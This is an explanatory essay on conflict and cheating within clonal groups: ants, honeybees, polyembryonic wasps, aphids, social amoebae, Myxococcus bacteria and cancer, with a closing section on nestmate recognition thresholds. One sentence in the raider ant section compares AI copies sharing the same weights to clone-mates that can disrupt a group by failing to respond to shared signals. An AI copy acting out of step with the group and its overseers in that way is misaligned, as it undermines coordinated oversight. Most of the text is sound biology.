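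*The Potential of Instrumental Insemination for Sustainable Honeybee Breeding* cites evidence that genetic diversity improves a colony's strength, disease resistance, foraging and survival, but the association between a queen's number of mates and her colony's honey yield was not statistically significant. Mating more often can also introduce disease. Roberts, Evison and colleagues (2015) showed in *The cost of promiscuity* that males infected with the gut parasite *Nosema* can pass it to queens in their semen. Such risks may help explain why queens in most eusocial species mate only once.

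## Conflict in ant, bee and aphid colonies of clones

If relatedness explains competition within insect colonies, members of a clone should have nothing to compete over, because their relatedness is 1. Biologists can test this prediction in several kinds of insect. Females of some ants and of one honeybee subspecies lay unfertilised eggs that develop into daughters, a process called thelytoky. Some parasitic wasps produce thousands of identical larvae from a single egg, and aphids reproduce mainly by cloning.

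Cooperation still breaks down among many of these insects, for three reasons. Different clones may live in one colony. Members of a single clone may fail to respond to the signals that coordinate them. A mutation may also turn part of a clone into a separate line that breeds more and works less. Hamilton's rule predicts conflict between different clones. It is less useful for predicting malfunctions among identical insects, because a malfunction need not benefit any of them.

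### Executions among identical ants

The clonal raider ant, *Ooceraea biroi* (*Cerapachys biroi* in older papers), has no queens. Every worker lays eggs for at least part of her life, and the eggs develop into workers without fertilisation. In *Non-nest mate discrimination and clonal colony structure in the parthenogenetic ant Cerapachys biroi*, Kronauer, Tsuji and colleagues (2013) studied colonies on the Japanese island of Okinawa. They never found more than one asexual lineage in a colony, and the average relatedness between nestmates was 0.99.

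These colonies nevertheless kill some of their own members. Workers drag an ant out of the nest, pin her down with her legs spread, and bite and sting her for hours or days, often until she dies. In *Enforcement of Reproductive Synchrony via Policing in a Clonal Ant*, Teseo, Kronauer and colleagues (2013) monitored 11 laboratory colonies of roughly 500 to 5,000 ants for 13 months to find out why.

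The attacks follow the colony's breeding cycle. The ants lay a batch of eggs together at the start of an 18-day reproductive phase. When the larvae hatch, the workers stop laying and begin a 16-day foraging phase, raiding the nests of other ant species for brood to feed the larvae. The adults lay again once the larvae pupate. About 85% of the attacks took place in the foraging phase, 5% in the reproductive phase, and the rest at the transition between them.

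Most victims could lay unusually many eggs. Only about 5% of ants in a normal colony have four to six ovarioles, the tubes in which eggs form, but such ants made up 92.5% of 201 victims. Of 198 attackers, 93.4% had two ovarioles. The victims' ovaries were as developed as those of ants in the reproductive phase. Their dark bodies suggested that they were about a month old, so they had probably just been through their first reproductive phase and had not stopped reproducing afterwards.

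The signal to stop laying eggs comes from the larvae. Teseo and colleagues set up 16 colonies, half of them without larvae, and on the third day moved larvae from some colonies into others. They dissected more than 1,300 ants over the following days and found that ants developed their ovaries only when there were no larvae. *Offspring chemical control of adult reproductive transitions in a social insect* (2026) identifies the likely signal, an airborne chemical that only larvae produce and that inhibits egg-laying in adults. It probably works by lowering an insulin-like hormone, since raising that hormone experimentally makes adults reproduce even when larvae are present.

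The victims could still have been cheats from a different lineage, so the team compared genetic markers. In eight colonies, the victims, their attackers and similar unattacked ants were identical at six to eight variable markers. Two more colonies each had two very slightly different genotypes, and neither was more common among the victims. The timing is also evidence against cheating. A selfish lineage would do better to lay extra eggs in the reproductive phase, when everyone is laying, than in the foraging phase, when other workers can easily detect it.

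Teseo and colleagues estimate that raider ant workers attack between 0.09% and 0.9% of all ants in their colonies. New mutations are unlikely to arise that often, so the victims probably have the same genes as their nestmates but differ in how active some of those genes are. An ant whose ovaries are too insensitive to the larvae keeps laying eggs. Raider ants are a useful comparison for AI copies, which share the same weights but can still respond differently. A member with the same genes or weights as the rest can disrupt a group just by failing to respond to a common signal, even if it has no separate interest of its own.

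The killing makes sense if out-of-step laying would lose the colony more young than the victim would have produced. Her eggs would hatch at the wrong time, and her larvae would inhibit workers that were due to lay. Teseo and colleagues argue that the cycle would disappear without policing, but they did not measure how that would affect the number of young. By their own figures, ants without larvae can develop ovaries and lay within five to nine days, so a colony with no cycle might produce more eggs than one that lays once every 34 days. The team replies that such colonies would then have replaced the cyclic ones, which has not happened. This inference is reasonable, but it is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of colonies with and without policing. The team also accepts that policing may have begun in an ancestor that reproduced sexually, where nestmates did have genetic conflicts.

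In a later experiment, described in *Dysfunctional reproductive physiology, and not reproductive activation, triggers policing in experimental colonies* (2013), researchers put ants with active ovaries into colonies in the foraging phase. The residents never attacked them, so active ovaries at the wrong time are not enough to trigger an execution. The victims in the earlier study carried an unusual mixture of surface hydrocarbons, and in smaller amounts than other ants, so workers may be detecting a sign that an ant no longer responds to the colony.

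Without genetic tests, researchers studying a species that clones itself can easily mistake conflict between different clones for conflict within one. Early studies of another ant, *Platythyrea punctata*, seemed to show policing within clones. Researchers later discovered that its colonies often fuse and so contain several clones, and that policing is more common in these genetically mixed colonies.

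### A mutant line inside a clone

Raider ants have also produced a line that is partly parasitic on its nestmates. *A caste differentiation mutant elucidates the evolution of ant social parasites* (Trible, Chandra and colleagues, 2023) describes winged pupae that appeared in the team's laboratory colonies of this species, in which nobody had reported a winged female. The adults shed their wings but kept other queen features, including larger eyes and more ovarioles. They were only about 4% longer than ordinary workers.

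To separate the effects of genes and upbringing, the team swapped eggs between the winged ants and the ordinary workers. The eggs always developed into their mother's type, even when the other type reared them, so the difference was genetic. The team then compared how many eggs each type laid and how much each foraged, using colonies of 16 ants for the foraging tests.

| Measure | Mutants | Ordinary ants |
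|---|---|---|
| Eggs per ant per day | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| Average raiding party in unmixed colonies | 3.9 ants | 8.8 ants |
| Raids that scouts started in evenly mixed colonies | 1.5 | 6.8 |
| Share of raiders in evenly mixed colonies | 29% | 71% |

The mutants lay about twice as many eggs and leave most of the foraging to others. All the mutant pupae survived to adulthood in colonies where mutants made up a tenth of the pupae or less, but only about half survived where mutants were the majority. Many died partway out of the pupal skin, perhaps because their bulky wings made it hard to shed.

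Trible and colleagues sequenced the genomes of two mutants and 15 ordinary ants from the same clonal line. Only 400 of about 169,000 variable sites differed consistently between the mutants and the ordinary ants, and 364 of these were on one chromosome. Along part of that chromosome, ordinary ants carry two different versions of the DNA, while the mutants carry two copies of the same version. The researchers think this single change produced all the mutants' distinctive traits, only a few generations before anyone noticed the mutants. However, the researchers cannot rule out that one of 28 small mutations elsewhere in the genome was the cause.

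The mutants show why cheating can occur even when relatedness is nearly perfect. Mutant and ordinary ants share almost all of their genome, but they differ at whatever change causes the extra laying, which is where relatedness matters for Hamilton's rule. If a mutant's young replace an ordinary ant's young, that change becomes more common in the colony, however similar the rest of the genome is.

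The mutants lay extra eggs, but their larvae survive less well than ordinary larvae when the two grow up together, which offsets the gain. In colonies where mutants were a minority, their share of the young did not differ significantly from their share of the adults. Like parasites, the mutants depend on ordinary workers, but the experiments do not show them spreading.

Ordinary workers did not attack the mutants while the team was rearing them. Raider ants therefore seem to tolerate the mutant line, with which they are in genetic conflict, even though they kill nestmates with which they have no such conflict. Their policing appears to respond to a particular malfunction, not to selfishness in general. The evidence for tolerance is weak, though, because the team noticed the lack of attacks in passing and did not test for aggression.

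### Different clones in one colony

In the Japanese ant *Pristomyrmex punctatus*, a cheating line has become established in the wild. The species has no queens, and females clone themselves when young and take over the work as they age. Some colonies also contain the cheaters, larger ants with more ovarioles that do hardly anything except lay eggs.

Genetic tests suggested that many of these larger ants were cheats rather than specialised breeders that helped the colony, much as a queen does. Researchers found 30 genotypes in one population, and one of them produced only large ants in all four generations sampled. This genotype lived in several colonies whose other members had different genotypes, so it must have moved between them. Large size alone doesn't prove cheating, however, because some genotypes that usually produce normal ants can also produce large ones, probably when food is plentiful.

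The cheats lower their colony's output. In the field, their nestmates reproduced less in colonies where cheats made up a larger share. In experiments reported in *Public goods dilemma in asexual ant societies* (Dobata and Tsuji, 2013), cheats did better than workers when the two lived together, but groups of only cheats produced no offspring. In Price equation terms, selection favours the cheats within colonies but acts against them between colonies.

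Dobata, Sasaki and colleagues (2011), in *Persistence of the single lineage of transmissible 'social cancer'*, estimated that the line had lasted between 200 and 9,200 generations. Even 200 generations is a long time for a line that cannot raise its own young and weakens the colonies it lives in. It survives because it can reach new colonies before the old ones fail.

When researchers introduced cheats into unfamiliar colonies, the residents attacked most of them as they would any outsider, and only 6.7% managed to join, according to *Colony introduction assays to study nestmate discrimination of the ant Pristomyrmex punctatus*. Because this defence targets strangers, it gives no protection against a cheat that has already joined.

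Different clones can share a colony without one exploiting another. *Colony Fusion in a Parthenogenetic Ant, Pristomyrmex punctatus* describes cooperation between unrelated ants in the same species. Teseo and colleagues cite work showing that workers gather together less in genetically mixed colonies, so unrelated ants may cooperate less closely than clone-mates. Low relatedness gives cheats an opportunity, but a colony of several clones can still function if each clone contributes.

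The Cape honeybee of southern South Africa shows how much damage one clone can do. In other honeybees, workers' unfertilised eggs nearly always become males, and fewer than 1% become females. *Identification of Multiple Loci Associated with Social Parasitism in Honeybees* reports that over 99% of the unfertilised eggs of reproducing Cape workers become females. Two of the egg's nuclei fuse, giving it the two sets of genes a female needs without a male's contribution.

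This ability changes what a worker gains from laying. The table gives her relatedness to different young if the queen mated with ten males.

| Young that a worker could help rear | Other honeybees (males) | Cape honeybee (females) |
|---|---|---|
| Her own | 0.50 | about 1 |
| Other workers' | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| The queen's | 0.25 | 0.30 |

A Cape honeybee worker who replaces one of the queen's daughters with her own gains 0.70 in relatedness, while an ordinary honeybee worker who replaces a brother with a son gains 0.25. Relatedness gives a Cape worker no reason to destroy other workers' eggs, because their daughters are as closely related to her as the queen's are. Pirk, Neumann and Ratnieks nonetheless reported in 2003 that Cape workers do destroy each other's eggs, which fits the idea that uncontrolled laying harms the colony.

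Cape queens also restrain their workers' reproduction. A reproducing worker's mandibular glands, near her jaws, can secrete a blend of chemicals like a queen's. *Reproductive parasitism by worker honey bees suppressed by queens* attributes part of the queen's control to her effect on these secretions. Other African honeybees have much less protection against Cape workers that enter their nests.

Cape workers have invaded colonies of a neighbouring subspecies, *Apis mellifera scutellata*, on a large scale since 1990. *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies* puts the losses at thousands of colonies a year. The invaders activate their ovaries, give off queen-like pheromones and lay eggs that become more parasites. The host queen disappears, and the clone gradually replaces the host workers. The clone cannot keep a colony running on its own,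 so the colony collapses within months.

All the parasites in the invaded region descend from a single worker. Cape workers vary genetically in how well they compete to reproduce, and this competition seems to have favoured one exceptionally dominant line. Its members are almost identical to one another but not closely related to the bees whose colonies they take over, so their high relatedness does not protect the hosts. It also does not make the parasites keep a host colony alive if the clone can spread faster by using up one colony and moving to the next.

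### Clones with sterile soldiers

Cloning occurs alongside extreme self-sacrifice in the parasitic wasp *Copidosoma floridanum*. The female lays her eggs in a moth's egg, and her young develop inside the caterpillar. Each wasp egg divides into many embryos, a process called polyembryony. *Long-read genome assembly of the Japanese parasitic wasp Copidosoma floridanum* reports that one egg yields more than 2,000 genetically identical wasps. Most of the larvae grow up to breed. The others become sterile soldiers, which have large mandibles and attack competitors inside the caterpillar.

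Because the relatedness (r) between clone-mates is 1, a tendency for some larvae to become soldiers spreads if each soldier saves, on average, more than one clone-mate that would otherwise have died. Other colony members don't have to force soldiers to give up breeding.

Soldiers sacrifice more for their own clone than for others. A mother commonly lays one female and one male egg in the same host, and each multiplies into a clone. A female soldier has a relatedness of 1 to her clone-mates but only 1/4 to her brothers. Female soldiers kill most of the males, which looks like severe conflict between the two clones.

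*Mass killing by female soldier larvae is adaptive for the killed male larvae in a polyembryonic wasp* argues that the killing may benefit both the male and female clones. Where brothers and sisters mate with each other before leaving, a few males can fertilise all the females, and each extra male eats food that could have fed another female. Mothers of many other wasp species avoid this by laying few male eggs. A *Copidosoma* mother cannot, because even a single male egg develops into many brothers. In the model, killing about 94–98% of the males is best for both clones, which agrees well with field data. Of 1,000 brothers, 20 to 60 would survive, and they would mate with more sisters than they otherwise could.

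This argument weakens if the young leave before they mate. A surviving brother could then fertilise unrelated females elsewhere, so the male clone would lose more from his death. In *Higher aggression towards closer relatives by soldier larvae in a polyembryonic wasp*, Dunn, Dunn and colleagues (2014) watched soldiers outside their hosts and compared broods from crosses within a strain with broods from crosses between strains. They were testing whether lower relatedness led to more aggression between the sexes, but the soldiers attacked closer relatives more, which shows that insects are not always gentler with closer kin. The result might fit the idea of a shared benefit if high relatedness goes with mating inside the brood, when surplus brothers are least useful.

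*Ecological correlates of sociality in Pemphigus aphids, with a partial phylogeny of the genus* reports at least 17 separate origins of social life in aphids, compared with one in ants and at most four in termites. Yet only about 1% of aphid species are social. Since cloning is common to the whole group, a relatedness near 1 cannot be enough to produce soldiers. The benefit to relatives must also exceed what the soldier loses, which requires something worth defending and a way for one aphid to defend it for others.

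A helpful act may not be altruistic. Wu, Boivin and colleagues (2010) point out in *Altruistic defence behaviours in aphids* that an animal defending its group may also be saving itself, or may be acting under coercion. A sterile soldier is stronger evidence of altruism than an aphid that can still breed, because the soldier has no future young to protect.

Aphid colonies are also not always pure clones. *Self and non-self recognition affects clonal reproduction and competition in the pea aphid* notes that wild aphids move about and that several clones often share a plant, which can hinder the evolution of soldiers. A soldier in a mixed colony spends part of her effort protecting aphids that do not carry her genes. Intruders have even less reason to help, and in 2001 Patrick Abbot and colleagues reported that they behaved more selfishly than residents in social aphid colonies, as Hamilton's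 rule predicts.

It is less clear how an aphid could tell clone-mates from other aphids. *The kin-selected context of dueling in horned aphids* found that relatedness did not affect which aphids an attacker chose, how long a contest over a feeding site lasted or who won. It reports very little evidence that aphids recognise clone-mates in any setting, though it acknowledges some contrary findings. Intruders could still behave selfishly without recognising anyone if moving to a new colony were enough to change their behaviour.

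## How cheats arise by mutation in clonal groups

Even a clone that keeps out all intruders becomes genetically mixed over time, because cells make mistakes when they copy their DNA. The winged raider ants probably began with a single genetic change inside one clonal line. Most of what biologists know about how such cheats arise and spread comes from studying microbes, which they can follow for hundreds of generations. The same reasoning applies to an animal's body, which is a clone of cells descended from one fertilised egg.

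### How many mutants a clone produces

*Endemic Social Diversity Within Natural Kin Groups of a Cooperative Bacterium* (Kraemer and Velicer, 2011) estimates how much variation to expect in *Myxococcus xanthus*, a soil bacterium that gathers into groups of about 100,000 cells when it starves. Its genome has more than 9 million DNA letters. If it miscopies them as often as the gut bacterium *E. coli*, about 5.4 times per 10 billion letters per generation, one new mutation arises in every 200 or so cell divisions, or several hundred in a group that grew from one cell. Kraemer and Velicer more cautiously say that a group should contain "at least dozens" of variants.

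Very few of these mutations produce a cheat. If u is the chance that a division produces one, and a single cell grows into a group of N cells, the group has gone through N − 1 divisions, so

expected number of new cheat mutations ≈ u × (N − 1)

The table assumes, for illustration, that u is one in a million.

| | Small group | Very large group |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 10,000 | 10 trillion |
| Expected new cheat mutations | 0.01 | 10 million |
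| Doublings needed to grow from one cell | 13 | 43 |
| Average share of cheats at the end | 7 in a million | 22 in a million |

Only one small group in a hundred would produce a cheat, while the large group is certain to contain millions. The share of cheats barely rises with group size, though, because it depends on the number of doublings. An error affects one of the two daughter cells, so each doubling adds about one cheat per two million cells. Cheats therefore remain a tiny minority even in an enormous group, unless they multiply faster than their neighbours.

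As with the raider ant mutants, the relatedness that matters is relatedness at the gene that causes the cheating. Gilbert, Foster and colleagues (2007), in *High relatedness maintains multicellular cooperation in a social amoeba*, give a cheat's relatedness to its group at that gene as

r = (share of cheats in its group − share of cheats in the population) / (1 − share of cheats in the population)

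When one new mutant arises among 10,000 cells, in a population with almost no other cheats, its relatedness (r) to its group at the mutated gene is only about 0.0001. If its descendants grow to a quarter of the group, r rises to 0.25.

### What a single-cell start changes

Suppose a cheat makes up 1% of a group's cells but 2% of the spores. If each new group grows from thousands of mixed spores, every group starts with about 2% cheats. The share can keep doubling, at least while cheats are rare. The cheats harm all the groups equally, so selection between groups doesn't stop the increase.

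If each new group instead grows from a single spore, which biologists call a single-cell bottleneck, 98% of the groups contain only cooperators and 2% contain only cheats. The cheats' relatedness at the cheating gene is 1, and they have nobody to exploit. If they cannot form a working group by themselves, their line dies out. *Group Maintenance in Aggregative Multicellularity* (Jahan, Larsen and colleagues, 2022) states that a new cheat benefits for only one generation.

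The bottleneck works best against "obligate" cheats, which cannot cooperate successfully even among themselves. A "facultative" cheat exploits others in a mixed group but behaves normally when alone. In a group grown from a single cell, it has no others to exploit but suffers no penalty, so it can persist. It is also less of a threat, because a population of only facultative cheats still functions.

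### Cheats among social amoebae

The social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* lets biologists test this because its groups do not have to start from one cell. The amoebae live separately in soil and eat bacteria. When food runs out, thousands of them gather into a slug that crawls towards heat and light and then turns into a fruiting body, a ball of spores on a thin stalk. The 20–25% of cells that form the stalk die. A clone that contributes less than its share to the stalk gets more of its cells into the spores.

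Gilbert and colleagues measured relatedness in fruiting bodies that had formed naturally, mostly on deer dung. They genotyped 88 whole fruiting bodies and found that 77% contained a single clone, which puts average relatedness at 0.86 or higher. They then tested 1,039 individual spores from another 75 fruiting bodies, 92% of which contained a single clone. Average relatedness in this second sample was 0.975, higher than in most eusocial insect colonies.

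They also worked out which cheats could spread under these conditions. In a group of cooperators, a cell has a 3/4 chance of becoming a spore. Suppose a cheat always becomes a spore in a mixed group, but a group of cheats alone loses a share k of its spores. If a share f of fruiting bodies contain only one clone, a rare cheat's average success is

f × (1 − k) × 3/4 + (1 − f) × 1

The cheat spreads only if this exceeds 3/4. When f is 0.77, k must be below about 10%, and when f is 0.92, it must be below about 3%. Even after allowing for sampling error, Gilbert and colleagues put the limit at about 17%. Therefore, only stalk-avoiding cheats that do little harm could spread.

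The amoeba mutant *fbxA⁻* produces few or no spores on its own. When mixed with normal amoebae, it took more than its share of the spores at every proportion tested, but the total number of spores fell as the mutant became more common. Gilbert and colleagues multiplied the mutant's advantage within the group by the group's output and found that it could invade only where relatedness was below about 0.25. They also grew 3,316 spores from 95 wild fruiting bodies, and all of them developed normally. Harmful cheats might still exist in the soil without entering fruiting bodies, but then they would not be cheating successfully.

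Amoebae can reach such high relatedness without a single-cell start because they divide faster than they disperse. Jahan and colleagues report that founding spores only a couple of millimetres apart grow into largely separate patches in the laboratory. Crowding also helps, because only cells at the edge of a growing patch have room to divide. A mixed patch therefore sorts into sectors that each contain one clone.

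### Taking the protection away

Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues (2011), in *High relatedness is necessary and sufficient*, tested what happens without this separation. *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG* (Walker, Sherpa and colleagues, 2023) describes the design. The 2011 team started 24 lines from one laboratory clone. In each round, a million spores hatched, fed, multiplied and formed fruiting bodies. The team then mixed the new spores thoroughly and spread a million of them on a fresh plate. The experiment ran for 31 rounds, or about 290 generations.

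All the amoebae in a line descended from the same clone, so relatedness across the whole genome stayed high. Mixing lowered relatedness only at genes that had mutated, by surrounding each new mutant with cells that lacked its mutation. This was enough for cheating to evolve, and by the end, 19 of the 24 lines took more than their share of the spores when mixed with their ancestor. On average, 31% of the clones in a line could no longer form fruiting bodies alone, and in one line 69% could not. The team tested a small number of these clones, and three-quarters of those tested cheated the ancestor.

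An experiment by Walker and colleagues suggests that the mutants' advantage came from the group stage, not from being better at catching bacteria. They moved nine lines from three wild strains to fresh plates every 48 hours, before the amoebae could form fruiting bodies. Among about 2,000 clones, none had completely lost the ability to fruit, though about 3% of those from the evolved lines grew misshapen fruiting bodies. The comparison is imperfect because the original mutants arose in a laboratory strain.

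Walker and colleagues also sequenced the original lines. One gene, *grlG*, had mutated in 14 of the 24, usually in a different way, which is very unlikely unless selection favoured the changes. None of the 29 genes with single-letter mutations was among 591 that earlier studies had linked to cheating or conflict. A cooperative amoeba can apparently become a cheat in many ways, so cheats can arise in a clone without one particular rare mutation.

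Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues also estimated how often cells lose the ability to fruit when selection does not favour the loss. They kept 90 lines for almost a thousand generations, repeatedly restarting each from one randomly chosen amoeba. No line lost the ability. If the rate were above about 1 in 30,000 per generation, there would have been at least a 95% chance of a loss in one or more lines. Washington University in St. Louis' *Close family ties keep cheaters in check, study finds* reports that, by the team's calculations, amoebae descended from one cell could divide for 100 generations or more before cheats threatened cooperation, and a colony would reach the size of a blue whale well before then.

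Mixing has a similar effect on other organisms. Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016), in *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, used two variants of the fungus *Neurospora crassa*, only one of which could fuse with other individuals. The variant that could not fuse remained cooperative. In every line of the variant that could fuse, cheats evolved that invested less in the body of the fungus and competed better after fusing with cooperators. Spore yield in those lines fell to about a third of its original level on average.

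However, success in a mixed population is not always due to cheating. In *Cheating does not explain selective differences at high and low relatedness*, Saxer, Brock and colleagues (2010) combined eight wild strains of *Dictyostelium*. One strain took over in all 12 populations kept at high relatedness, and three predominated in all 12 kept at low relatedness, but they concluded that cheating did not explain the difference.

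High relatedness may not be the only reason harmful cheats are missing from the wild. *In the social amoeba Dictyostelium discoideum, shortened stalks may limit obligate cheater success* suggests that such cheats do badly even when they have partners to exploit, because the resulting stalks, which lift the spores, are shorter. Some mutations also damage the cheat itself. Jahan and colleagues describe mutants that have a faulty adhesion protein and slide towards the back of the slug, where spores form. On laboratory agar this gives them more than their share of the spores, but in soil their weak adhesion keeps them from joining the slug. A further mutation could in principle remove such a drawback and leave the advantage, so this protection may not last.

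### Collapse and recovery in Myxococcus

*Myxococcus* bacteria hunt in swarms and release substances that kill and digest other microbes. When they starve, they build fruiting bodies, and more than 90% of the cells may die in the process. In *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites*, Fiegna and Velicer (2003) put mixtures of cheats and normal *Myxococcus* through repeated cycles of starvation and regrowth. Some cheats persisted alongside the normal bacteria, but others drove the population to extinction and died out with it.

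In 2006, Fiegna, Velicer and others reported a bacterial population that recovered after a cheat caused it to crash. They started with a mixture of normal bacteria and a cheat that could not form spores alone. According to Jahan and colleagues, the cheat spread until too few cooperators were left to exploit, and the population crashed to extremely few spores. During the fourth cycle, one of the cheats acquired a new mutation that let it form spores without help. This line, which the researchers named "phoenix", outcompeted both the cheat and the original cooperator at every frequency they tested, and apparently took over completely.

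The recovery shows that a mutation can restore cooperation as well as destroy it. It depended on the right mutation appearing before the last spores were gone, so it doesn't show that collapsing groups usually recover. Unlike the original cooperator, the phoenix line could beat the cheat when the two were mixed.

Cooperators can evolve resistance too. In a 2011 experiment, Manhes and Velicer replaced the cheats with fresh ones in every cycle, so that only the cooperators could evolve. After 20 cycles, the cooperators did better than the cheats in mixtures. They also helped unevolved cooperators in the same mixture, but only when cheats were present, so Manhes and Velicer compared the effect to policing in social animals. Keeping the cheats from evolving made it easier for resistance to evolve. But when Levin and colleagues later let cheating amoebae evolve as well, the cooperators still became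 resistant without turning into cheats themselves.

Clones within natural *Myxococcus* groups differ in ways that could allow cheating. Kraemer and Velicer took 48 clones from each of ten wild fruiting bodies and found differences within eight of the bodies. In five, some clones produced far fewer spores than the rest when grown alone, and in one fruiting body the poorest clones produced no viable spores. Such clones are cheats only if they also gain from being mixed with others. Jahan and colleagues say that nobody has isolated an obligate cheat of this species from nature.

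The variation seems to come mostly from mutation. A later study sequenced 120 clones from six wild fruiting bodies. Clones from the same fruiting body differed by only a few mutations, and the researchers could trace them to a recent common ancestor. Unless each new group starts from a single cell, such mutants can travel together from one group to the next, so a cheat may have several generations to spread.

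### Cancer as cheating inside a body

In an animal, most cells never contribute to the next generation. They support the eggs or sperm, which carry almost the same genes, much as sterile workers support a queen. A cancer begins when mutations cause a cell line to multiply at the body's expense. Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues (2015), in *Cancer across the tree of life*, describe five kinds of cooperation that cancer cells abandon:

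- Normal cells limit how much they divide.
- They die when the body needs them to.
- They specialise in different kinds of work.
- They share resources.
- They maintain the material and conditions around them.

Bodies have other defences against cheats besides relatedness. Jahan and colleagues compare these defences with the ways microbes suppress cheats, and give apoptosis, the orderly self-destruction of a cell, as an example. A large animal needs such defences even if mutation produces only a few cheats per million cells, because one cell line that escapes control can grow into a tumour.

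Starting each generation from a single cell can't prevent cancer in the body where it arises, but it normally prevents the cancer from reaching that animal's offspring. The cells of a lung tumour, for example, cannot become eggs or sperm, so they die with the animal however well they multiply. Selection between animals also favours those that suppress cancer for long enough to breed.

Cancer cells cheat the body, but they may also begin to cooperate with one another. *Principles of cooperation across systems* suggests that tumours could contain competing clusters of cells. Clusters whose cells produce growth factors or improve their surroundings would grow faster, and cells might leave less cooperative clusters for more cooperative ones. Some cells might divide less and support others that keep dividing.

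A few cancers have escaped the usual limit by moving between animals. Dogs pass on a genital tumour when they mate, and Tasmanian devils pass on facial tumours when they bite each other. Living cancer cells enter the new animal and grow there, so each tumour line descends from the cells of one animal and has outlived it. The dog line is thousands of years old. Such a line can survive killing its host if its cells reach another animal first. The cheating line of *Pristomyrmex* ants persists in the same way.

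### Which groups became complex

A many-celled body can form in two basic ways. Cells can stay together after they divide, which makes the group a clone, or separate cells can gather, as in *Dictyostelium* and *Myxococcus*. *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* counts more than 50 origins of multicellular life, and *Group-selection via aggregative propagule-formation enables cooperative multicellularity* counts at least 25. The second paper gives a moderate estimate that complex bodies arose only twice, in animals and in land plants, or more often if fungi are included. Both animal and land plant cells stay together after dividing.

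In 2013, Roberta Fisher and colleagues tested whether this is part of a wider pattern. They compared species whose groups can contain different clones with species whose cells stay together to form clonal groups. The species with clonal groups had more cell types and were more likely to have sterile cells and to be unable to live as single cells. We would expect this if the risk of cheating keeps cells in mixed groups from depending on each other completely.

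Low relatedness cannot be the whole explanation, since wild *Dictyostelium* groups are almost clonal and still have only a few kinds of cell. Starting from a single cell may matter because it makes relatedness high in every generation, not just on average. Different clones may also work badly together even when neither cheats. Jahan and colleagues describe *Myxococcus* lines that evolved separately in the laboratory and soon became incompatible, although they had never been exposed to a foreign clone. If one line changes the signals it uses to coordinate swarming, for example, another line may no longer respond correctly.

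In some organisms, cells can form groups both by staying together and by gathering. Ros-Rocher, Reyes-Rivera and colleagues (2026) describe one in *Clonal-aggregative multicellularity tuned by salinity in a choanoflagellate*. Choanoflagellates are the closest living relatives of animals, and in this one the saltiness of the water influences how the cells form groups.

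## How colonies recognise members, and how parasites get in

A worker gains from helping at the nest only if the insects around her are relatives, so a colony has to keep outsiders away from its food and brood. Telling colony members from outsiders is called nestmate recognition, and ants, bees, wasps and termites do it mainly by the hydrocarbons on the body surface. Workers attack most of the outsiders they detect, but some animals, called social parasites, still live off the labour of colonies they don't belong to. Most well-studied social parasites exploit another species, though the Cape honeybee clone exploits its own.

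### A shared odour and a learned template

The waxy coat originally protected insects against infection and drying out, according to *Friends and Foes from an Ant Brain's Point of View*. Colonies of the same species have the same hydrocarbons in their coats but in different proportions, which gives each colony its own odour. An ant detects the odour by touching another ant with her antennae or holding them close by.

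Each ant's genes affect the blend of chemicals she makes, and a large colony has too many members for a worker to learn each one's blend. *Phenotypic Plasticity of Nest-Mate Recognition Cues in Formica exsecta Ants* describes the Gestalt model, in which nestmates even out their blends by grooming each other and passing liquid food from mouth to mouth (trophallaxis). *Wax On, Wax Off* adds that ants pick up each other's chemicals from the nest soil.

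Biologists describe recognition as comparing a label with a template. The label is the blend an insect carries, and the template is a worker's memory of how members of her colony smell. She tolerates a small mismatch and attacks if the mismatch is large. *Neural Mechanisms and Information Processing in Recognition Systems* points out that colony odour and template can both change over time, so a worker can't rely on what she learned when young.

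Workers in the same colony differ in which odours they treat as foreign. *Distributed nestmate recognition in ants* cites experiments by Newey and colleagues in which individual weaver ants reacted consistently to similar odours, but nestmates differed in their reactions to the same odour. An outsider that gets past one worker may therefore still provoke the next.

The odour shows that an insect belongs to the colony, not that it is kin. It usually identifies relatives because most insects that grow up in the same nest are related. The mixing of odours among nestmates should make kinship harder to detect within the colony, since a worker's full sisters and half-sisters end up smelling alike.

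An experiment on clonal raider ants separated colony membership from kinship. In *Tolerance toward foreigners in ants requires chronic exposure for establishment* (2026), Bailly, Rossi and colleagues studied young ants, whose odour was still faint, living in colonies of a different clone. Rockefeller University's *How ants distinguish friend from foe* reports that after a month the ants smelled like their foster colonies and showed no aggression towards them. When the researchers then cut off all contact, aggression returned within about a week, though brief occasional meetings prevented this. The ants' odour also drifted back towards that of their own clone, and their former nestmates eventually attacked them.

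Ants that had lived apart from their own clone since the egg stage still accepted its members, which doesn't fit a purely learned badge. Rockefeller University describes this as intrinsic recognition of their own genotype. A simpler possibility is that an ant learns partly from her own body odour.

### Where to draw the line

In 1989, the biologist Kern Reeve worked out how strict a worker should be about accepting other insects. Reeve's acceptance threshold is the degree of mismatch between label and template above which a worker rejects another insect (Suarez, 2020). Nestmates vary in smell, and some outsiders smell similar to the colony, so any threshold leads workers to reject some nestmates and accept some outsiders. A stricter threshold admits fewer outsiders but also turns away more nestmates.

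Suppose guards score each arrival from 1 to 5 for how much its odour differs from the colony's. Of every 100 nestmates, 40 score 1, 30 score 2, 20 score 3 and 10 score 4. Of every 100 outsiders, 10 score 2, 20 score 3, 30 score 4 and 40 score 5. Turning away a nestmate counts as 1 unit of harm to the colony, and letting in an outsider counts as 5. The last three columns give the total harm per 1,000 arrivals.

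| Highest score accepted | Nestmates rejected | Outsiders accepted | Cost if 1% are outsiders | Cost if 10% are outsiders | Cost if 30% are outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0% | 594 | 540 | 420 |
| 2 | 30% | 10% | 302 | 320 | **360** |
| 3 | 10% | 30% | 114 | **240** | 520 |
| 4 | 0% | 60% | **30** | 300 | 900 |
| 5 | 0% | 100% | 50 | 500 | 1,500 |

When outsiders are rare, the guards do best by accepting scores up to 4, even though this lets in 60% of the outsiders. As outsiders become more common, the best cut-off falls to 3 and then to 2. A colony that admits some intruders may therefore be making a sensible compromise.

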